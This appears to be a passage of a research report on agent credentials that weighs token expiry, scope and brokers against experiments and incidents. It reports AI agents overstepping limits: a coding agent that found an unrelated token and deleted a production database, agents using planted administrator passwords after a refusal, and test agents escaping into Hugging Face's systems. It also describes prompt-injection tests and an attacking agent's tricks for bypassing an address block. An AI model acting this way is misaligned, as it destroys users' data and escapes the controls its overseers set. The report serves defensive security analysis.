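With the broad token, the service executed 1,649 of the 2,054 improper requests. The other 405 failed for unrelated reasons, so they should not be counted as requests that the narrower permissions stopped. The broad token's expiry time gave no protection because the agents used the token before it expired.

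Sender constraint did not improve on the narrower token, but the experiment included no token theft, which is what sender constraint protects against. The external policy program gave the same protection as the narrower token, but typical requests took 14 to 24 milliseconds instead of about two.

Hagverdiyev points out that zero is the expected result when permissions are enforced correctly, because the researcher wrote the correct list for every task. The service never refused a request that was on the list, but the experiment did not check whether agents finished their work properly. In an earlier pilot, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice. The list permitted both payments because it could not specify that one was enough.

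Kaya and colleagues found the same limit in real database software. They compared each system's default account with a restricted account based mostly on the vendor's own guidance. On Valkey, which stores pairs of names and values, the share of trials that permanently lost original records fell from 11.1% with the default account to zero with the restricted one. Nearly all of those losses came from commands that empty a whole database, which the restricted account could not run.

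On PostgreSQL, a widely used relational database, the share stayed at 4.9%. Applications normally need to delete individual rows, so the restricted account allowed it. It therefore also allowed agents to follow an injected note telling them to delete cancelled orders, which had caused about half of the losses with the default account. In six of 36 trials of a task to free up disk space, PostgreSQL blocked the agent from dropping or emptying a table, and the agent deleted rows instead.

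The restrictions had little effect on ordinary work, lowering success on simple tasks by at most nine percentage points. On three of the systems, however, the models succeeded too rarely for any drop to be measurable.

Other defences vary in how much useful work they prevent. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), Progent, which applies fixed rules to each tool's name and arguments, cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The share of tasks completed without an attack fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. In *CT0* (2026), one guard reduced successful attacks from 16 of 64 to four but cut completed tasks from 23 of 32 to 13. Another guard allowed only two attacks, and the agent still completed 22 tasks, so a large loss of useful work is avoidable.

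*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) enforced permissions in the kernel, the part of an operating system that controls what programs can reach. The kernel blocked all 2,095 calls that a misled model attempted outside its permissions. The researchers took each task's permissions from AgentDojo's reference solution, which lists the functions needed, but a company has no such list when an employee gives an agent a new task.

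The age of the models also affects these results. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) used recorded runs of a GPT-4o version from May 2024, in which a standard AgentDojo attack succeeded in 300 of 629 cases. Kodathala tried the same type of attack on the two 2026 models and had no successes in 20 pairs on each. Defences tested on the old runs, or on GPT-4o as Progent was, therefore had more successful attacks to prevent than they would with current models. But 20 pairs are too few to rule out a success rate of 10%, and an attacker who can revise the text after each failure may do better.

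### Withdrawing permission during a task

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested what happens when an owner withdraws approval after an agent has begun work. In one set of tasks, a coding agent fixes a bug, tests the fix and prepares to publish the software, and the owner then revokes the approval. In all twelve cases, a service that checked only whether the software was unchanged published it, while a service that checked the approval again at the moment of publication refused.

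The models would not have reliably prevented this on their own. In a separate study of five models, those that received no notice mostly took actions they were no longer allowed to take, even when they had a tool that could have revealed the change. A prompt notice stopped nearly all such actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. The extra check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that takes about 50 milliseconds. Most agents in the publishing tasks recovered well from a refusal by publishing to a test system for which they had separate permission.

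Revocation after an alarm is harder to evaluate. *Optional Traps* (2026) used a small language model as the attacker and ran 20 sessions under each condition. The attacker exported genuine data from an unprotected service in every session, and in none after the service's weaknesses were fixed. The researchers then added bait that triggered revocation, which cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions, but the fixes had already stopped the theft. They did not test revocation on the unrepaired service, where it might have made a difference.

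### The missing test of token lifetime

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies only token lifetime, although that would be the most direct way to test whether short-lived tokens are enough.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, come closest. They compare permissions that last for a whole task with permissions that end after each step. Their measure counts the permissions an agent holds but does not need at each step, and adds the counts together:

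E = Σₜ |Aₜ \ Pₜ|

Here Aₜ is the set of permissions available at step t, Pₜ is the set that step requires, and the backslash removes the second set from the first. Suppose an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, each of which requires a different permission. If it holds all three throughout, it has two unneeded permissions at every step, for a total of six. If it receives each permission when first needed and keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If it loses each permission when the step ends, the total is zero.

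Yu and colleagues then gave Qwen2 7B a simulated mail task. After the model had sent an approved message, injected text asked it to send another to an outsider. The model tried in all 12 attacked runs. The second message went out in all nine runs with lasting permissions and in none of the three where the permission had ended. Repeated runs under each policy produced the same sequence of events, so they amount to little more than one observation per policy. The researchers also told the system exactly which permission each step needed.

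A token expires after a set time, regardless of how far the agent has progressed. Average run times in this experiment were between 30 and 42 seconds, so even a five-minute token issued at the start would still have been valid when the model tried to send the second message.

A direct test would keep the agents, tasks, permissions and attacks the same and vary only the token lifetime, perhaps using five minutes, one hour and 24 hours. Some attackers would copy tokens and use them after various delays, while others would steer the agent through injected text. Shorter lifetimes should make attacks with copied tokens succeed less often but hardly affect steering. The researchers would also have to count legitimate tasks that fail because a token renewal goes wrong.

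An experiment comparing token lifetimes is feasible. If steering succeeded 30% of the time with the longest-lived tokens, about 1,250 independent runs per lifetime would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 25%. Hagverdiyev ran 1,280 attacked trials on each model, although many repeated the same scenarios.

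## How quickly exposed credentials are found and used

A short-lived token stops a thief only if it expires before the thief uses it. Researchers have measured how quickly thieves act by planting credentials and waiting for someone to try them. The shortest delay they recorded was ten seconds. Some keys that developers leaked by accident still work after more than a decade.

### Planted keys on decoy servers

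No legitimate program uses a planted credential, also called a canary credential, so anyone who tries one must have copied it from where the researcher left it.

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an experiment with honeypots, decoy servers meant to attract attackers. When a visitor opened a file that looked like a developer's configuration, the server supplied newly created AWS credentials and recorded the visitor's network address. The credentials were genuine, but their role's policy denied every action, and any attempt to use them triggered an alert.

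Between 29 August and 3 September 2026, six machines rented from Google's cloud took 52 or 53 sets of credentials (hrbrmstr gives both numbers). They apparently ran the same script, which posed as the web crawlers of AI companies and tried dozens of file names, including those of files where coding tools such as Cursor and Aider keep their settings.

On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials and, ten seconds later, sent 19 requests to Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels took one credential and tried it on Bedrock ten seconds later. The article's summary applies the ten-second figure to every theft, but the text gives times for only these two, and the Brussels machine doesn't appear in the honeypots' own logs. The figure is therefore good evidence that a thief can use stolen credentials this quickly, but weaker evidence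 that thieves usually do.

The stolen credentials were already temporary, and AWS issues temporary credentials for at least 15 minutes. Even a 20-second lifetime would not have stopped either attempt, because the thief received each credential as soon as the honeypot created it. AWS refused the Bedrock requests because of the role's policy.

Another attacker stole canary credentials with some machines and used them from others, making 34 calls in one second. longform.social describes a similar case in which one machine tried 1,139 file names in 19 seconds, and a second machine used the stolen AWS keys 28 to 48 seconds after the theft. Blocking the first machine's address would not stop the second. A sender-constrained token would not work from either machine, as long as the private key was not in the stolen file.

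Attackers who use stolen credentials quickly also reveal themselves sooner. A company could put a canary, a fake password that triggers an alert when read, in its secret store alongside the real ones, under a name that no task requires. If an agent reads it, the agent is either following injected text or looking for access it wasn't given, and the company can end its session well before the token expires. But ending the session would not protect any real password the agent had already read.

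Honeypots can't measure the delay when a thief saves a key to sell later. They also leave out the time it takes to find a key, because they start timing when the thief already has it. *LLMjacking in the Wild*, by the security company Entro, includes that time. Entro leaked working AWS keys with limited permissions, and the first attempt to use them came after 17 minutes on average and nine minutes in the fastest case. A 15-minute credential would have expired before the average first attempt but not before the fastest, while a one-hour credential would still have been valid in both cases.

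### A fast attack on an old leak

An attacker can use a secret within minutes of starting to search for it, even if the secret leaked much earlier. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who search GitHub for application secrets with ARTEX, an open-source framework that lets agents run security-testing tools. In one case, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an agent found an application's client secret, signed in to Microsoft Entra ID, and began copying data from Azure Key Vault five minutes after the search started. When some requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, the agent corrected them in about 28 seconds.

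Those five minutes are the length of the attack, not the time since the secrets leaked. Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, reports that the secrets in this campaign were "still-valid" when the attackers used them. A leaked one-hour token would have worked only if the search had happened within that hour. Expiry could therefore have prevented even an attack this fast, unless the attackers were watching for new leaks as they appeared.

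### What happened to secrets in prompts

Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, applies the canary method to text that people and programs send to AI models. Moore is chief research officer at Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems. From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained secrets that existed nowhere else, such as web links, passwords and AWS keys. The AWS keys belonged to empty accounts with full logging. Dragos could trace each attempt to use a secret back to the prompt, model, router and privacy setting, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*.

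A router such as OpenRouter forwards a prompt to one of many providers that run the model, so the prompt may pass through several companies. Some requests go to an open marketplace, where the cheapest seller gets them. Every company that handles the prompt can read all of it and the reply.

Dragos mapped these routes in two ways. Its requests included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own network address and the time of the fetch. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wrapped the next company's error message in its own, and the nested messages revealed the chain of companies. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

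Attackers were stealing prompts at three providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The largest theft involved a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The attackers took every request from those periods, including some the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that they were copying traffic as it arrived. If so, a customer's request for "zero data retention", a promise not to store prompts, could not have prevented the theft.

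In some cases the attackers tested the keys within hours. They then listed stored files, searched Secrets Manager for more secrets and tried to create their own AWS users, making tens of thousands of API calls in all. A user created this way keeps its access after the stolen credential expires, so a credential that can create users needs protection beyond a short lifetime.

Some people read the prompts without having to break in. Certain marketplace sellers offered models at the lowest price and logged the requests. A person on a home internet connection in France took passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand into a server's administrator login. A Chinese AI laboratory's system fetched the planted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked not to be collected or retained.

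Copies of prompts can also last a long time. One link appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it, and people opened it on six devices within two minutes. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) also reports that a large American provider fetched a link more than two months after a single request. On 22 November OpenRouter removed three providers, which it did not name, and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the addresses it forwards requests to.

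A couple of hundred stolen AWS keys in two million prompts is a rate of about 0.01%, which is a poor estimate of the risk to any one company. A customer of the affected provider would have lost every secret it sent during those periods, while a customer who used only secure providers would have lost none. Dragos also chose which routes to test, and its mix probably differs from a typical company's.

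### What this means for an agent's context

An agent exposes a secret more often than a person who pastes it into one prompt, because agent software usually resends the context at every step. If an agent fetches a password at step 3 of a 40-step task, the password can go out in 37 further requests. Suppose that attackers can read 1% of routes and the router picks a new route each time. The chance that they read at least one copy is then

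1 − 0.99³⁷ ≈ 31%

If all the requests take the same route, the chance stays at 1%. The 1% is an assumption, but the calculation shows why a company that lets a router change providers should be especially careful about secrets in the context.

A 15-minute token would have helped against some of these thefts, because it would have expired before the attacker tested it hours later. But one attacker, who had apparently compromised two providers, almost immediately used secrets sent to both of them. An API key without an expiry date would have remained usable in either case. It is safer to keep the secret out of the context by using a tool server or a credential broker. McDaniel (2026) points out in *Dragos Canary Study* that a privacy setting binds only the first company on the route, so customers can't get the same protection by contract. McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells a tool that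 blocks secrets before they reach a prompt, but the argument also supports other methods of keeping them out.

Agents can also cause the breach at the provider. Cornelißen lists Together AI, Phala and Novita as providers that have publicly confirmed incidents. Dragos did not name the three providers it found, so they may not be the same ones. At Together AI, a coding agent working on a public GitHub repository published a token for a private data store. Someone used the token to download samples of customers' prompts and search them for credentials that the customers had included.

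At Phala, an attacker took over a server that was running without its full protections and could read requests as the server processed them. The affected period lasted about 18 days, so the attacker could have read each new token an agent sent through that server.

### Agents that collect credentials

In September 2026 Google published an account of attackers who used agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. Riley (2026), in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, reports that the attackers, who were probably after money, first broke into an organisation's cloud systems. They then assembled a group of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions for scanning and collecting. The agents dealt with technical problems and changed network addresses without an operator.

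*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes agents taking credentials that belonged to third parties. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the agents took at least one every 11 seconds on average, which is too fast for a person to investigate each theft as it happens.

The six hours cover the whole campaign, so they don't show how soon the attacker used each credential. If the attacker collected everything before using any of it, a 15-minute token taken in the first hour would have expired by the end. If the agents tried each credential as soon as they found it, nearly every token would still have worked. The agents' traffic also came from the victim's own network addresses, so a rule that accepts an organisation's keys only from its own network would not stop an attacker in this position.

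Google said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack in use. In this case, a person broke in and prepared the instructions, and the agents did the repetitive work, but even this much automation makes the speed of collection a problem.

### The attack on Perplexity

In December, the AI company Perplexity described a failed attack on its systems (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies*, 2026). In late October and early November, an agent spent two weeks looking for AWS credentials that would let it run two advanced AI models on Bedrock. It once sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Whenever Perplexity's limits slowed one account, the agent opened another. It used more than 40 accounts and about 290 intermediary addresses, so no single account showed the full extent of the attack.

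One of the agent's methods exploited a Perplexity feature that fetches web pages for users. Machines on AWS can obtain temporary credentials from an internal address that outsiders can't reach. If the agent could get Perplexity's server to fetch that address, the server might return the credentials. When Perplexity blocked the address, the agent wrote it in other number formats and tried web pages that redirected to it. It also used a domain name that led to a harmless address during the security check and to the internal address a moment later.

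Every attempt failed because Perplexity's software looked up the destination and checked it at the moment of connection. If the software had checked the name earlier, it would have approved a destination that then changed. Santos-Grueiro's publishing tests also showed the advantage of checking at the last moment. A shorter token lifetime would have added little protection, since an attacker who can reach the internal address can keep requesting new credentials.

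Perplexity is the main source for its own successful defence, and it credits its own agent product with noticing the attack. The attacking agent's failure to steal Perplexity's credentials also doesn't show that such agents usually fail. An exposed server contained the attacker's working files, including material on the two other known targets, and *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the agent stole secrets from both.

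### Secrets that stay in public code

The agent that attacked Perplexity also searched public code repositories, including old versions of files. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, 34% more than in 2024, according to The Hacker News' *The Credential Layer Is Expanding Faster Than Security Teams Can See It* (2026). The count doesn't show how many of those secrets still worked when a stranger found them, and some of the growth may reflect more code.

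For *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), Truffle Security searched a collection, completed on 7 August 2025, of 224 million public repositories. On 27 and 28 July 2026, it tested each suspected credential with the service that had issued it, and 543,699 still worked. It counted each credential once, using the earliest date for any that appeared in several places. The median age of the working credentials was 784 days, and the oldest was an AWS key from 2009.

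The ages are approximate. The collection has no history of changes, so Truffle Security dated each leak by the last change to the file. If a developer edited the file after adding the key, the leak is older than it appears.

The median also doesn't describe leaked credentials in general. The count excludes keys revoked before the test. It also excludes anything published after the collection closed, so even the newest credential had been public for about 354 days. Truffle Security found 3.72 working credentials per million files from 2014 and 11.62 per million from 2025, but this apparent rise is harder to interpret because owners have had 11 more years to revoke the older ones.

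A few of the credentials may also be meant to be public. The count includes 33,343 Google API keys, and developers normally publish the keys they use to display maps on web pages.

The case for expiry still holds, because any credential with a lifetime of 90 days or less would have stopped working long before the test. Automatic blocking is less complete. GitHub now stops developers from publishing secrets it recognises unless they override the warning, but 51.8% of the working credentials were of types it doesn't block by default.

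### How short a lifetime has to be

The table uses the measurements to show whether credentials of different lifetimes would still have worked. It assumes that each credential leaked as soon as it was issued, which gives the thief the most time to use it.

| Observation | Delay | 15-minute credential | 1-hour credential | 24-hour credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot keys, two timed thefts | 10 seconds | Works | Works | Works |
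| Honeypot keys tested from a second machine | 28 to 48 seconds | Works | Works | Works |
| Leaked working keys, fastest attempt | 9 minutes | Works | Works | Works |
| Leaked working keys, average first attempt | 17 minutes | Expired | Works | Works |
| AWS keys in stolen prompts, in some cases | A few hours | Expired | Expired | Works |
| Return visits to links in prompts | 2 to 3 days | Expired | Expired | Expired |
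| Working credentials in public code | 354 days or more | Expired | Expired | Expired |

Replacing a permanent key with a 24-hour token protects against people who find it days or years later. Cutting the lifetime to one hour also defeats thieves who wait a few hours, as some did with the keys from stolen prompts. A further cut to 15 minutes is harder to justify from these data, because it changes the result only for Entro's average. Affecting the automated thieves on the honeypots would require lifetimes of seconds, and most agents could not practically renew tokens that often.

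If a developer publishes a key on GitHub, an attacker's automated scanner may try it within minutes, and another attacker may find it two years later. Expiry blocks the later attempt but can't undo what the first attacker did. A secret that could cause serious damage at once, such as one that can delete a database, therefore also needs narrow permissions or sender constraint.

These delays come from a small and uneven sample. Honeypots attract attackers who scan for easy targets, and who are likely to be faster than a person reading through stolen files. Many of the firms that publish such figures also sell a remedy, which gives them a reason to emphasise the fastest attacks and the largest totals. GitGuardian and Truffle Security sell tools that find leaked secrets, and GitGuardian sponsored the Help Net Security article, in which one of its employees promoted automatic replacement of credentials.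 Truffle Security's count is less open to exaggeration than most, because the issuing services accepted the credentials it counted.

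## Incidents with long-lived credentials

Planted credentials show how quickly thieves act, but they don't give access to anything valuable. Accounts of real incidents describe what happens when a credential works, often in enough detail to judge whether a shorter lifetime would have helped. The best-documented incident involving an agent did not involve theft.

### PocketOS: a deletion in nine seconds

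In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database while working on something else. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept the database with the hosting company Railway.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it hit a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage where a database keeps its files. It searched for a token to authorize the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single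 request, Railway's API carried it out without requiring confirmation, and the production data was gone nine seconds later.

The recent backups disappeared too, and the newest one Crane could recover was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars whose bookings had vanished. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover the rest of the data.

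Railway was able to restore the deleted data. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer is running again with all its data. Tom's Hardware also reports that the data was restored, apparently in full. Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters even if a customer has not set up backups. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen, which helps explain why Crane believed they were lost.

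The deletion almost certainly happened on 24 April. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives that date, and Crane wrote on a Saturday that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday.

### Which remedy would have saved the database

Four faults combined to cause the loss, and each has a different remedy.

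| Fault | Remedy | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| A working token lay in a file | Expiry | The request fails, unless somebody created the token shortly before |
| The same | Credential broker | The agent finds no token, but can send any request the broker allows |
| The token could delete production data | Scope | A token for domains alone cannot delete a volume |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | Approval, or a delay before deletion | A person can refuse the deletion or undo it |
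| The agent chose to delete | Written rules | Little, since the agent already had rules against destructive commands |

Expiry would probably have prevented the deletion. Neither account gives the token's age, but a one-hour token left over from an earlier job would have been useless unless that job had ended within the past hour. But this protection depended on the agent's task. If Crane had asked the agent to change a domain, it would have held a fresh token with the same power to delete, and the deletion took only nine seconds, so no practical token lifetime would have stopped it.

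Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that Railway offers no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and the project tokens can be limited to a single environment. PocketOS's token had the widest scope, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the narrower choices obvious.

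Those narrower choices might not have prevented the deletion. They limit where a token works, but Abdelwahab mentions limits on what it can do there only for outside applications that connect through OAuth. A company usually needs custom domains for its live service, so a token for managing them would have to work in production. If that token could also delete volumes there, the agent could have deleted the same data. After the incident, a user replying to sungkhum in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* was still asking for scoped keys.

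A broker would have had a similar problem because Railway's API uses GraphQL, in which the caller sends every command to the same address and writes the action in the body of the request. A broker that filters only by address and request type cannot tell a domain change from a volume deletion. It would have had to read the body and allow only the commands for domains.

Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would slow down a person but not an agent, which can copy the name into its request. A text message is safer if the agent cannot read the phone's messages.

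Railway chose a delay instead. Customers could already undo a volume deletion in its dashboard for 48 hours, and Railway extended this to the API. A delay suits deletions well because they need no approval, and someone has to act only if something goes wrong. But it covers only deletions that go through Railway. In another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data to a command run inside the database asked for the same help as PocketOS. The customer was told that the two cases were very different because Railway's safeguards apply to the volume. So an agent with a database password could still cause a loss that the delay does not undo.

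Railway also offers a newer connection for agents, with short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools and a choice of projects when the user gives consent. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing, so Abdelwahab's conclusion that an agent cannot "go rogue" there is too strong. Aembit sells identity management for software and has a commercial interest in replacing long-lived credentials. After the incident, it recommended replacing them, but also said services should check destructive requests when they arrive, taking into account the environment and the intended use.

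### The agent's "confession"

The PocketOS agent looked for another credential after it met an obstacle, and agents have behaved similarly in experiments. In Kaya and colleagues' tests, nearly every agent that used the planted administrator password did so after the database had refused a request.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. One of these prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. The agent had sent a request to Railway rather than run a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover the deletion, though its purpose clearly did.

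This explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model writes such an answer from the text in its context, which by then included the deletion and an angry question, and the answer can be plausible but inaccurate. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution for the same reason. The request is much better evidence, and Crane and Abdelwahab both print the same request.

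On other points, the evidence comes from two parties with something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers and blamed both Cursor and Railway, and Abdelwahab's post also promotes Railway's products for agents. Their agreement on the main facts makes those facts more credible, particularly Railway's admission that its API deleted production data immediately.

### Salesloft Drift: tokens for hundreds of companies

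Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. In August 2025 thieves used those tokens to copy the records.

An attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. The attacker then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found that the attacker used them from at least 8 to 18 August. The attacker counted each company's accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then exported large amounts of data. One query requested up to 10,000 support cases.

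The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. It later reported that 22 had confirmed by September that they were affected. The true number could be anywhere between the two, since some companies may not have investigated or may have preferred not to say.

Shorter access tokens would have done little to stop the theft, because the thieves also had refresh tokens. If access tokens had lasted one hour, the thieves could have used the refresh tokens to get a new one every hour for the ten days. Their access ended on 20 August, when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens. Expiry could have ended it sooner only if the refresh tokens had lasted less than ten days, but the thieves could still have copied a great deal of data on the first day.

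Sender constraint would have been more useful if Drift kept the private keys somewhere the attackers could not reach. Restricting the tokens to Drift's own servers could also have helped. Of the 20 network addresses that Larsen and colleagues list, 18 belong to Tor, which hides its users' locations. The attackers might have got around this restriction by sending their queries from inside Drift's AWS environment, but that would have given Salesloft another chance to notice them.

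Narrower permissions would also have reduced the loss. A chat agent may need to look up one visitor's record, but it hardly needs 10,000 support cases at once. Nobody could approve every routine lookup, but Salesforce could reasonably have required a person's approval for an export of that size. Railway's remedy, a delay that lets the customer undo the action, would not have helped here because a company can't undo the copying of its data.

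A broker would not have solved the problem, because Drift already kept many customers' tokens in one place, as a broker does. According to a Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*, one token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift.

The thieves then searched the stolen records for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake, which customers and support staff had presumably pasted into them. This is the strongest case for expiry, because a one-hour credential pasted into a support case the previous month would have been useless to the thieves. Larsen and colleagues advise companies to search their own records for the prefix that marks a long-term AWS key.

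The theft is evidence about how a supplier stored its agent's tokens, and the same thing could have happened to a supplier of ordinary software. Nothing suggests that the chat agent itself misbehaved.

Salesloft was slow to explain the breach. On 20 August it asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce without telling them about the stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google disclosed the theft six days later, and on 28 August it extended its warning from the Salesforce connection to every system connected to Drift. Salesloft gave a fuller account in September, but CyberScoop noted that the company still had not explained how the attacker entered its GitHub account or Drift's AWS environment. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the credential used to enter Drift's AWS environment was itself long-lived.

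### Vercel: keys in environment variables

Vercel hosts websites and applications, and its customers often store API keys and database passwords in environment variables. According to Vercel (2026), an attacker compromised Context.ai, an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. The attacker then took over the employee's Google account and Vercel account, entered an internal Vercel environment, and decrypted some customers' variables.

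Vercel published its first notice on 19 April 2026 and told affected customers to replace their keys immediately. It also warned that deleting a project, or even the whole account, would not remove the danger. A stolen database password still works after the website that used it is deleted.

The attacker would have had much less to steal if these customers' programs had obtained a one-hour credential each time they needed one, instead of keeping a permanent key in a variable. Some losses might still have occurred, since Vercel describes the attacker as fast and very familiar with its systems.

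Short-lived access might also have stopped the attack earlier. According to a timeline from the security company Securonix (2026), malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February, after the employee downloaded cheats for the game Roblox. Context.ai blocked an intruder from its AWS environment in March but did not yet realise that someone had stolen OAuth tokens. Expiry limits how long stolen tokens work even when nobody knows to revoke them. How much a short lifetime would have helped depends on when the attacker first used the tokens, which Vercel's bulletin does not give.

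The security company Trend Micro first put the start date around June 2024, but a later version of its analysis gives approximately February 2026. Anyone who used the earlier date would have overestimated the duration of the stolen access by about 20 months.

Vercel already let customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which meant that the running program received the value but nobody could read it back afterwards. The attacker decrypted only variables without this mark. The feature works a little like a broker, except that the program still receives the key. As with Railway's narrower tokens, customers had to choose the safer option themselves. Vercel has since announced stronger defaults.

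Limiting Context.ai's permissions in the employee's Google account might have prevented the takeover, but Vercel does not describe those permissions. Requiring a second employee's approval before anyone decrypted many customers' variables at once could have helped at the last step.

### Coding assistants that expose configuration secrets

Coding agents can also expose long-lived secrets without deleting anything. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, TechRadar, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review. It then read all the variables on the computer and exposed live passwords. The assistant reportedly read entire configuration files in ten sessions, and the exposed secrets included production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system.

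This case deserves little weight because the evidence for it is poor. The article is tagged with the security company NordLayer and its AI Scout product, the headline relies on the assistant's own admission, and there appears to be no independent account. The behaviour is still plausible for an agent that can run commands.

Researchers have better evidence about a related leak in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Before running a new command, Claude Code prompts the user for permission, and one option is "allow always". Lakera, a security company, explains that choosing this option saves the exact command in a settings file inside the project, so any password in the command is saved too. A developer who publishes the project without excluding that file also publishes the password.

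Lakera searched about 46,500 software packages and found the settings file in 428, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). About one in 13 of those files (33) contained live credentials. In November the security company Apiiro reported finding 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public GitHub repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). Secret scanners often miss these leaks because the credential is inside a saved command, where they are not designed to look for it.

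In this case the approval step caused the leak. The user meant to approve an action, but the software stored the secret along with it. A broker would prevent this, because the command would never contain the real key. Short expiry times would make most of the saved credentials useless by the time a stranger downloaded the package, and a narrow scope would limit the damage from any that still worked.

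### No comparison group

Collections of incidents can preserve early mistakes. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a public monitor entry with an AI-written summary, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But according to Crane's post, PocketOS had waited 30 hours for an answer about recovery, and its customers were already working from the old backup by then. Railway later recovered the missing data, so adding up losses from such entries would overstate the total.

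Even an accurate collection of incidents cannot show how much a credential's lifetime matters. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Suppose that 150 of them, or 80%, involved a long-lived credential. This would not be evidence against such credentials if 80% of all agents used them, because agents with short-lived credentials would then be causing damage just as often.

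To make the comparison, researchers would need to know how many agents use each kind of credential, how long the agents run and what they can reach. Companies rarely publish those figures. They also have little reason to report that an agent found an old token but could not use it because it had expired, so the public seldom learns when short lifetimes work. Intruders have also used temporary credentials, but the cases above all involve credentials that lasted too long, so they include no failures of short-lived ones.

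## An incident with temporary credentials: Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They stayed for about two and a half days, and several of the credentials they used were temporary. The incident is therefore a test of how much short-lived credentials help against a persistent intruder.

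Hugging Face published a detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, and OpenAI followed with a detailed technical report in August. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) goes through Hugging Face's timeline one credential at a time. Delinea sells credential management, so its account of the events is more trustworthy than the remedies it recommends.

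The accounts differ on some times. Delinea dates an agent's first read of a cluster token to 10:10 on 11 July, about six hours before the first command that OpenAI confirms was run on a Hugging Face machine. Intervals calculated from these times (all in UTC) are therefore approximate.

### The agents and their test

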